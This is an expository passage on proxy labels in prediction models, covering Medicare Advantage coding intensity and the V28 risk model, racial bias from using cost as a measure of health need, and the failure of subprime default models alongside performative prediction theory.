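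People who switch may also differ from those who join a private plan as soon as they become eligible for Medicare. Two recent studies found even more selection in this second group than among switchers. The coding estimate also depends on a strong assumption, since members of private plans could be sicker in ways that age, sex and poverty do not capture. MedPAC added further characteristics to its model, but they made little difference. Recent studies using other methods give slightly higher estimates of coding.

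MedPAC also argues that it is implausible that there is no selection or extra coding, because the plans' own bids would then imply that they provide care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. Three recent studies put the saving at 12% to 16%, and MedPAC's estimates imply 18% for 2026. The comparison is a useful check, although two of the studies used small, unrepresentative samples.

These replies make it hard to believe that the overpayment is close to zero, but its exact size is much less certain. Within a year, MedPAC lowered its projection of the 2025 overpayment from 20% to 17%, almost entirely because coding turned out to be lower than expected. Plans also spend much of the $76 billion on extra benefits, such as dental care and lower charges for patients, rather than keeping it all as profit. People in traditional Medicare help pay for these benefits through higher premiums.

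### The V28 model and the uniform cut

Geruso suggested in 2015 that the payment formula should give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. The government's latest formula, V28, which the agency phased in from 2024 to 2026, does this. It drops some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often, such as angina, and limits the payments for others. Under the previous formula, V24, insurers received more for diabetes with complications than for diabetes without them, and private plans reported far more complications. Under V28, insurers receive the same amount for both.

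The new formula, V28, has worked fairly well so far. MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores in 2024 would have been 18% too high under the old formula, V24, and 9% too high under V28. The insurers that had coded most heavily lost the most. V28 lowered the excess by 23 percentage points among insurers whose scores had been more than 25% above traditional Medicare's, while insurers slightly below traditional Medicare lost less than two points. The targeting was still rough, since three insurers with excesses just under 15% under V24 had excesses of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

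The improvement may also fade. When an earlier formula removed some overused diagnoses, coding grew faster during the changeover, as insurers and doctors adapted to the new list. MedPAC projects that scores will be 10% too high in 2026, but it assumes that coding will grow as fast as it recently did under the old formula, and does not explicitly account for insurers learning the new one.

The other defence is much cruder. The law requires the agency to cut every private plan's scores by at least 5.9%, and the agency has never cut them by more than the minimum. If scores are 10% too high, the cut leaves them about 3.5% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035). MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% cut would remove the average excess. But a uniform cut can only be right for an insurer with average coding. The table shows the resulting overpayment for a person whose score should be 1, with a base rate of $12,000.

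| Insurer's coding | No cut | 5.9% cut | 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional Medicare | $0 | −$708 | −$1,116 |
| 10% higher | +$1,200 | +$421 | −$28 |
| 20% higher | +$2,400 | +$1,550 | +$1,061 |

The insurer that codes like traditional Medicare loses $708 on this person because the cut assumes extra coding that it did not do, and a larger cut would increase the loss. In 2024, about half of insurers, covering 16% of members, coded less than the cut assumes and so lost money from it. Eight of the ten largest insurers coded at least five percentage points more than the cut assumes.

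Higher coding also affects which plans people choose, because insurers spend part of the extra money on extra benefits. MedPAC gives an example of plans that cover the same people at the same cost. One codes modestly and can afford $15 a month in extra benefits. Another codes more, which raises its average risk score from 0.97 to 1.03, and can afford $52. A third codes modestly but can afford $49 because its top quality rating earns it a bonus. In this example, the extra coding pays for slightly more benefits than the top quality rating does, so an insurer that doesn't inflate its scores may lose customers to one that does.

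MedPAC would prefer to remove the main sources of extra codes first, use two years of diagnoses to make traditional Medicare's records more complete, and then adjust for any remaining difference. That adjustment could include larger cuts for the insurers that code most. This would be fairer than a uniform cut, though an insurer just above the threshold for a larger cut would have a reason to code slightly less.

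Insurers warn that lower payments will mean fewer benefits or higher charges for patients, and this has happened to a limited extent. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, cites an analysis of the first two years of V28, which found that insurers passed on to their customers only 17% to 24% of the expected reduction in payments. Studies of earlier cuts found that they passed on about half.

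### Chart reviews

Many of the extra diagnoses come from *chart reviews*, in which an insurer searches patients' medical records for conditions missing from the doctor's claim. Some insurers use AI to pick the records most likely to raise revenue. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought insurers $24 billion in 2023. Another $15 billion came from diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, which are check-ups or home visits that often rely on a questionnaire. Allowing for overlap, the two sources brought in about $34 billion and account for roughly half of the extra coding. For these diagnoses, no other record from that year shows a doctor or hospital treating the condition.

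CMS (2026) announced in April that from 2027 it will stop counting some of these diagnoses, those from *unlinked* chart reviews, where the insurer adds a diagnosis without connecting it to a particular visit. The rule exempts people who have just changed insurers. *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that CMS did not adopt the new version of the risk formula it had proposed for 2027 and kept the 5.9% cut. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that even with the new rule, average payments to plans will rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion.

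CMS expects the rule to make payments 1.5% lower than they would otherwise have been. KFF gives several reasons why the effect could be smaller. Only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022 were unlinked. V28 has already made some of the most common ones worth less, including many cases of vascular disease. And the rule requires only that the insurer link a diagnosis to a visit, not that anyone treated the condition, so insurers can keep some of the money by working harder to find visits to link.

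## Health-care cost as a measure of need

Medicare's payment formula predicts spending because the government wants to know what each person's care will cost. Many American hospitals and insurers have used similar predictions to choose which patients should get extra help. These predictions still used cost as the label, although the hospitals and insurers wanted to measure need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of the use of cost to measure need. It examined a commercial algorithm that predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients but gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. This happened without anyone gaming the measure, and even though the developer had left race out of the data.

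### Who got extra care

The algorithm picked candidates for *care management programs*, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates.

Ideally, a hospital would enroll the patients whom the program would help most. That is hard to predict, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the program. Health systems therefore used need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developer then used cost as a proxy for need, assuming that these patients would also cost the most.

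Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

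The study also used the patients' health records to compare how sick people with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the study also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

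Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate their share without the bias, the study simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5%. This figure is more a measure of the disparity than a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

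### Equal illness, unequal cost

The algorithm was close to fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black patients with the median score later had costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients had higher average costs than white patients because they were sicker. But they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them received treatment late.

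All these patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport, child care or time off work. Relations with doctors may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine how much of the cost gap each cause explained, but any of them would make spending understate need.

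### Why more data would not have helped

Suppose the label L is the target T plus another term u:

L = T + u.

Here T is what a patient's illness would cost to treat with ordinary access to care, and u is the difference between that and actual spending. Given enough data, a model that predicts L from a patient's features X will learn

E[L | X] = E[T | X] + E[u | X].

If u is purely random, its average is the same for everyone and the model ranks patients correctly. But if u is lower for people who have trouble getting care, and their features are correlated with that trouble, the last term lowers their rank. More data makes the estimate of that term more precise but does not remove the term.

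For example, suppose each chronic condition adds $1,500 to a patient's yearly cost and poor access subtracts $1,800, about the average gap in the study. A patient with five conditions and poor access has an expected cost of $5,700. A patient with four conditions and good access has an expected cost of $6,000, so the model ranks the healthier patient higher, however many records it is trained on.

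Removing race does not solve the problem, because a history of few specialist visits can also indicate poor access. Adding features can make the ranking worse. If the developer added each patient's distance from the nearest clinic, the model might predict costs more accurately and therefore give even lower scores to sick people who live far away.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe this kind of bias as harder to detect than others. One possible correction is to find evidence unaffected by the bias. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) gives a method for using such evidence to recover the true outcome from a biased record. Blood tests could provide this evidence, since a patient's blood sugar does not depend on what the hospital later charges, but results exist only for people who were tested.

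### What changed with the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, which they call avoidable costs, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
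|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice didn't matter.

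Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and chance could easily account for the difference. Enrolling the same number of patients, starting with those in the worst predicted health, would have made it 29.2%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop this into an improved version of the product.

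According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Researchers have since focused more on remedies than on measuring the harm. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, an evidence review hosted by the US National Library of Medicine, found 58 relevant studies, 41 of which dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities.

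An alternative to changing the label is to keep it and require the algorithm's results to satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular requirements of this kind often harm people in marginalized groups, and can even make every group worse off. In the care program, a better label helps to find sicker patients of any race. If the program instead kept cost as its label and added a quota for Black patients, the quota could be filled with those who cost the most rather than those who are sickest.

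### A closer look at the errors

A lower average score for a group can have two causes. The group may include more patients of a kind that the model misjudges regardless of race, or the model may misjudge the group's members more than similar patients in other groups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They used 48,784 synthetic patient-years released with the 2019 study in place of its confidential records. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions, then compared predictions with outcomes within sets of medically similar patients.

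The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions when the actual average was 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the data, and too high for the four healthier groups. For the sickest 3%, it predicted 4.3 conditions when the actual average was 7.7.

Both explanations were partly right. The underestimated third contained 49% of the Black patient-years and 33% of the white ones. Within that third, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Modenesi and colleagues trained one model on costs and another on conditions. The conditions model had no detectable racial gap within any group, though a small one remained overall. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check for racial bias alone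 would have missed.

These results come from synthetic data, so the exact figures may not hold for real patients. Modenesi and colleagues also judged both models by the number of conditions, which favors the model trained on conditions. The 2019 study's laboratory results are stronger evidence that cost understated illness, because they do not depend on which diagnoses a doctor recorded.

### The stroke example

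A recorded diagnosis is also a proxy. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) illustrates this with stroke. A stroke usually enters the data only if the patient seeks care, a doctor orders the right test and someone records the result. A model trained on these records therefore predicts a combination of having a stroke and getting a diagnosis. Signs of heavy health-care use help predict a recorded stroke, even when they are unrelated to the blood supply to the brain.

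Suppose 20 strokes occur among 1,000 people who see doctors often and 20 among 1,000 who seldom do. If doctors diagnose 18 strokes in the first group and 10 in the second, frequent users of care will appear 80% more likely to have a stroke. A hospital that used a model trained on these records to decide whom to scan would scan more of the frequent users and find more of their strokes. The next year's data would exaggerate the difference further.

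Doctors can also misjudge whom to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors test some patients for heart attack unnecessarily and fail to test others who need it. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A patient who has a heart attack without chest pain may go untested, and a model trained on the diagnoses would treat that patient as healthy.

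*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related problem in models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Part of what the model is supposed to predict may be barely detectable from an electrocardiogram. If only certain patients get the test that confirms the diagnosis, that part can seem predictable among those patients even though it isn't in general.

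The number of chronic conditions, the label that improved the care program's rankings, has the same problem. Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the count understates their illness, and the true disparity is larger than the study found. In the synthetic data, the converted score overestimated the number of recorded conditions most among patients without routine laboratory tests, predicting 0.92 when the records showed 0.20. Some of those patients were probably healthy, but others may have had undiagnosed conditions.

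### When cost is the right target

One defence of the algorithm is that a payer can legitimately want to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the developer's choice was partly reasonable, because care management programs are meant to save money as well as improve health.

Predicting cost is defensible when the decision is about spending itself. An insurer setting premiums or reserves needs to know what its customers will cost, including the effect of poor access to care. Underestimating their illness does not matter for this purpose if the forecast of their bills is right. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly accepts cost forecasts for pricing and reserves but warns that predicted spending alone may be the wrong way to identify people who would benefit from more care.

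For a care program, the defence is weak even if the payer cares only about money, because the payer's savings depend on how much the program would *reduce* a patient's costs. A patient on dialysis will probably be expensive next year whatever a nurse does, while a cheaper patient with badly controlled asthma might avoid several trips to the emergency room. Evidence on these programs suggests that they save money mainly by preventing such crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

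In the label experiments, the model trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. Black patients' share of the high-risk group was also about 50% larger under the avoidable-cost model than under the total-cost model. The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, nearly as much as the total-cost model. A payer hoping to prevent emergencies therefore had little financial reason to prefer total cost. But some of these "avoidable" costs can't be avoided, since no program could prevent every hospital stay. A hospital with more suitable candidates than places in its program could learn which patients' costs it can reduce by assigning some places at random and comparing the results.

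The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so the developer could not have defended it as a predictor of cost without describing the product differently. The description matters because doctors have more reason to look for sick patients with low bills if they know that a score predicts spending than if they think it measures need.

### Finding the fault before deployment

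Psychologists and social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call *constructs*. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many unfair algorithms result from a mismatch between a construct and its measure, and sets out seven aspects of validity to check. The table applies them to the use of cost as a measure of need.

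| Aspect of validity | Question | Result for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, since cost also depends on access |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Broadly, but less well for patients with poor access |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Yes, since access to care affects it |
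| Predictive | Does it predict related facts left out of the model? | Yes, but equal scores mean worse laboratory results for Black patients |
| Hypothesis | Does it support established findings about the construct? | Only partly, since it understates racial differences in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

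The check on content would have been the easiest, because it requires no data. Anyone who listed reasons why two equally sick people might have different medical bills would soon have thought of access to care. This would have given the developer a reason to investigate, though it would not have shown how large the problem was.

Testing convergent validity, or whether the algorithm's scores agreed with other measures of need, could have been misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with other poorly validated measures gives false reassurance. A Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so an algorithm could do very well in it and still be a poor guide to need.

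Jacobs and Wallach also treat the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%, as a warning about discriminant validity. But Black patients made up only 12% of the sample, so the figure might not have alarmed anyone who didn't already know how much sicker they were. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops a more formal test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended construct, which could reduce the dependence on prior expectations.

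The most informative check would have been a test of predictive validity, which is essentially what the 2019 study did. A hospital could have run the algorithm on an earlier year's claims, grouped patients by score, and compared the blood pressure and laboratory results of Black and white patients within each group. It already had the records and did not need the algorithm's code.

Those records would still have missed illness that nobody had tested for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are fundamentally unobservable from those that people could measure but usually don't for practical reasons, and gives detailed assessments of health needs as an example of the second. A hospital could therefore take an audit sample, as life insurers do, by having nurses assess a few hundred randomly chosen patients, including some who rarely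 see a doctor. Assessing everyone would be too expensive, but a sample would cost little compared with running the program for the wrong patients.

Checking a proxy label is useful only if the developer is willing to drop a label that fails. *proxymate* (2026) describes a tool for testing proxy outcomes, mainly in online products. In two cases, the tool's users rejected every proxy they considered, and so avoided using a personalization model trained on biased outcomes.

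## Credit data and the loss of local knowledge in US mortgages

The credit scores that American mortgage lenders used in the late 1990s were at first better proxies than medical spending, which understated some patients' needs from the start. But within ten years, borrowers were defaulting far more often than earlier borrowers with similar scores. This could happen without anyone falsifying a score, because lenders had less and less reason to find out anything that the scores left out.

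### Hard and soft information

*Hard information* is anything about a borrower that an outsider can verify. For a mortgage, the two main items are the credit score and the *loan-to-value ratio*, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The usual score, FICO, summarises a person's credit history. Most scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk of missed payments. The score does not cover income or assets, but the loan-to-value ratio partly makes up for this because people with savings tend to borrow less against their homes.

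*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) defines *soft information* as anything about the borrower or the property that is hard to document or verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that the applicant's employer is about to close, or notice that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Gathering soft information takes time, but a lender that keeps the loan has a reason to do it because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults.

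Many lenders sell their loans rather than keep them. In *securitization*, a financial firm pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors see the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the interest rate. They cannot check a loan officer's impressions, so they pay the same price for two loans with the same figures. Among subprime mortgages, which go mostly to people with recent credit problems, the securitized share rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

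### Why the same score can mean a worse loan

Suppose 1,000 people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio apply for a mortgage. 800 have steady finances and a 5% chance of default, and 200 have precarious finances and a 40% chance. The lender earns $10,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $50,000 on a default. On average, the lender earns $7,000 on a loan to a steady applicant and loses $14,000 on a loan to a precarious one. Interviewing everyone costs $500 per person and identifies 150 of the 200 precarious applicants.

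If the lender keeps its loans, the interviews are worth doing, because they cost $500,000 and prevent $2.1 million in losses. The lender makes 850 loans, and 60 borrowers (7.1%) default.

Now suppose the lender sells 85% of its loans, chosen at random. Investors know that the lender doesn't interview applicants, so they pay what the average loan to all 1,000 is worth, and the lender makes $2,800 on each sale. Refusing a precarious applicant would save the lender an expected $2,100 (15% of $14,000) but cost it an expected $2,380 in profit from the sale (85% of $2,800). The lender is therefore better off not interviewing anyone, even if interviews are free. It lends to all 1,000 applicants, and 120 of them (12%) default.

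A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans would predict 71 defaults among these 1,000 borrowers, which is 49 too few. The scores are no more manipulated than before. However, the earlier default rate depended on loan officers turning people away, and the data used to fit the model did not include those rejections.

Life insurers that stopped taking blood samples still had a reason to keep checking a random sample of customers, because they had to pay the claims. A lender that sells most of its loans has much less reason to check its borrowers, because the risk of default on those loans passes to the buyers.

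### Interest rates that follow the score

Rajan and colleagues tested this account on about 2.9 million subprime home-purchase loans made from 1997 to 2006 and later securitized. They could not observe soft information directly, but if loan officers used it to set interest rates, borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio would often pay different rates.

In 1997, a borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio accounted for only 3% of the variation in mortgage interest rates. The share rose to 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at the bottom of the scale, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most. The standard deviation of rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600, and by about 0.05 for higher scores.

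Lenders were also standardising their contracts in these years. That could have made rates more uniform, but it doesn't easily explain why the change was largest for low scores. Cheaper funding doesn't easily explain it either. It might have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but lenders would still have charged those borrowers more, so rates should have become more varied.

In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) also report that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew. One would expect this if the rate had once reflected a loan officer's judgement and later mostly repeated the information in the credit score.

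### Where the default model failed

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model's inputs were the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. The researchers used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans.

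| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The borrowers of 2004 looked safer on paper than those of 2001, partly because their average credit score had risen from 611 to 639, but defaults fell much less than the model predicted.

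The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. They were also larger for borrowers with little or no documentation. Even when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underestimated defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points for these borrowers, and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. There had been no significant gap in 2001 and 2002. Local economic trouble is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two kinds of loan were common in mostly the same postcodes.

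As a check, they fitted the model to loans with little documentation from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults for 1999. The average error was under one percentage point, and the same kind of test for 2000 gave a similar result. The model therefore predicted defaults on new loans well while lenders' incentives stayed roughly the same.

Borrowers could also have caused these errors by inflating their scores before applying. Rajan and colleagues looked for scores that dropped soon after the borrower got the loan, which would suggest a temporary boost. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were worse for those with low ones.

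### House prices and what investors knew

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reject the popular story that the mortgage industry deceived investors. Lenders had been selling mortgages to investors for decades, and by 1995 companies that specialised in this made nearly 60% of mortgages. Investors could see the credit score, loan-to-value ratio and level of documentation for each pool, and they received monthly data on every loan. They knew that many borrowers had not documented their income.

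Foote and colleagues argue instead that investors were wrong about house prices. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on a pool of new subprime loans under several scenarios. They expected losses of 17.1% if house prices fell by 5% a year, but gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. Prices fell further, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%. The analysts had understood fairly well what would happen to these loans if prices fell. Many industry insiders also lost money, including executives at another investment bank, Bear Stearns, who had put their own savings into its subprime funds.

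Much of this is compatible with the loss of soft information. In Rajan and colleagues' theory, as in the example of the 1,000 applicants, investors pay less for the loans because they expect lenders to stop screening. An investor who is told that a borrower has no documents still doesn't know what a loan officer would have found by asking.

House prices explain a large part of the errors. Rajan and colleagues gave their yearly refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. It hardly changed for loans from 2001 to 2004, most of which were assessed while prices were still rising.

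The finding therefore holds up best for the earlier loans, where the errors are smaller but cannot be due to falling prices. For 2006 loans, the loss of soft information can explain at most 6.1 percentage points of the 33.2% default rate, and possibly less. The model's data included few falling markets, so it could not capture how steeply defaults rise when many people owe more than their homes are worth. Lost soft information probably made subprime loans worse, but it does not explain most of the defaults in the crash.

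In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a different challenge. They tested default models on mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Both standard and machine-learning models quickly became inaccurate on loans from later years, including after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's features at the time of the loan relate to later events, such as movements in house prices. Default models can therefore fail without a securitization boom, but this doesn't explain why the errors in the subprime data were worst where soft information should have mattered most.

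The two explanations suggest different remedies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mortgage lenders to keep part of the risk of many loans they sell, which gives them a reason to screen borrowers. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the lender would have to keep about 46% of the risk for interviews to be profitable once investors were paying the higher price for screened loans. Foote and colleagues doubt that such rules can prevent a bubble, because lenders who expect house prices to rise will gladly keep the risk. They would prefer a housing finance system that can withstand large swings in house prices.

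### From the Lucas critique to performative prediction

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique, because the default model's coefficients held only while lenders had the same reasons to screen borrowers. More data from before those reasons changed does not help, and a longer history can make the model less accurate by mixing loans from different periods. This is a problem for bank regulation because the international Basel II rules set banks' required capital partly by using such models.

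*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical model of predictions that change what they predict. In one example, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants it thinks are risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a prediction rule and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty for error, when the rule meets a case z, then the rule's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

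PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

An *optimal* rule has the lowest performative risk of any rule. A *stable* rule is the best rule for the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same rule back.

A stable rule can differ from an optimal one. A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the data it produced, but whether it is optimal also depends on how the data would change under another rule.

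Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose half of applicants have a warning sign. The bank predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for them and 0.5 − θ for everyone else, and sets interest rates accordingly. The actual default rate is 0.5 + μ + εθ for people with the sign and 0.5 − μ − εθ for the others. Here μ is the real difference in risk, and ε is how strongly the bank's own prediction affects defaults. The stable rule is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal rule, judged by average squared error, is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

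| Rule | θ | Predicted defaults, with sign | Actual defaults, with sign | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the bank acts on it | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank retrains the first rule on each new set of loans, θ rises from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and soon settles near 0.25. The predictions then match the outcomes, so the bank has no reason to look further. The optimal rule, which is optimal only in minimizing the bank's error, widens the difference between the groups. It makes defaults more common among people with the sign and rarer among the rest. This makes outcomes easier to predict, but applicants with the sign are worse off.

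### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always reach a stable rule. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a forecast gives at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the model forecasts a jam, the road stays empty, so the retrained model forecasts a clear road. The next day drivers crowd onto it and cause a jam, and the forecasts keep alternating forever.

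Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

In this general condition, ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best rule, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. The condition means that people must not react too strongly to small changes in the rule, and that the data must point clearly enough to one best rule. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable rule to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the loan example, the distance falls to a fifth each round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives this condition and notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails.

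Stable and optimal rules are close together when the data react only weakly to the rule, but they can be far apart when the reaction is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining is guaranteed to converge, but the only stable rule has the highest performative risk of any rule.

A stable rule can also lead to worse results in a simpler way, as with the 1,000 mortgage applicants. If the lender refits its model after it stops interviewing, the model predicts that 12% will default, and 12% do. The model is stable and accurate on average, but the lender can't tell from the model's errors that borrowers with the same score defaulted only 7.1% of the time when someone interviewed them.

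Retraining the model each year helped with the real subprime loans, but too slowly. It cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. One reason is that the theory assumes a given rule always produces the same data, but in the mortgage market, house prices and investors' demand for loans were changing at the same time. The stable point had therefore already moved by the time the model was fitted to last year's loans.

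Modelers also have to choose how much old data to keep. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that using the last two rounds of data can guarantee convergence in more cases than using the last round alone, but that averaging over more than five rounds guarantees it in fewer. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on loans from both good and bad economic times generally made their standard models more stable but did little for a random forest, a machine-learning method.

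### Default models that borrowers can influence

Strategic classification, in which people change their own features to get a better decision, is a special case of performative prediction. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, apply it to default models. Their lender first estimates how a feature x predicts repayment among earlier borrowers who had no reason to manipulate it:

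probability of repayment = F(a + bx),

where F converts a score into a probability, a is the intercept and b is the weight on the feature. Later borrowers know the formula and can pay to make x look higher. People with low scores have the most to gain, because a small improvement lowers their interest rate the most.

If the lender keeps using the old formula and then re-estimates it on the new borrowers, the intercept, the weight or both fall. The exception is a feature with b = 0, which has no predictive power to lose. Gamba and Hennesy call this a qualified version of Goodhart's law.

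They find that when a manipulable feature is a strong enough predictor, a lender may do best to give it *more* weight, contrary to the usual advice. Suppose each borrower can either leave their score alone or raise it by exactly 20 points. If half of them raise it, the lender cannot tell whether a score of 640 was originally 640 or 620. If everyone raises it, the lender can subtract 20 points from every score and lose no information. Giving the score more weight can lead everyone to raise it by making manipulation worthwhile for every borrower.

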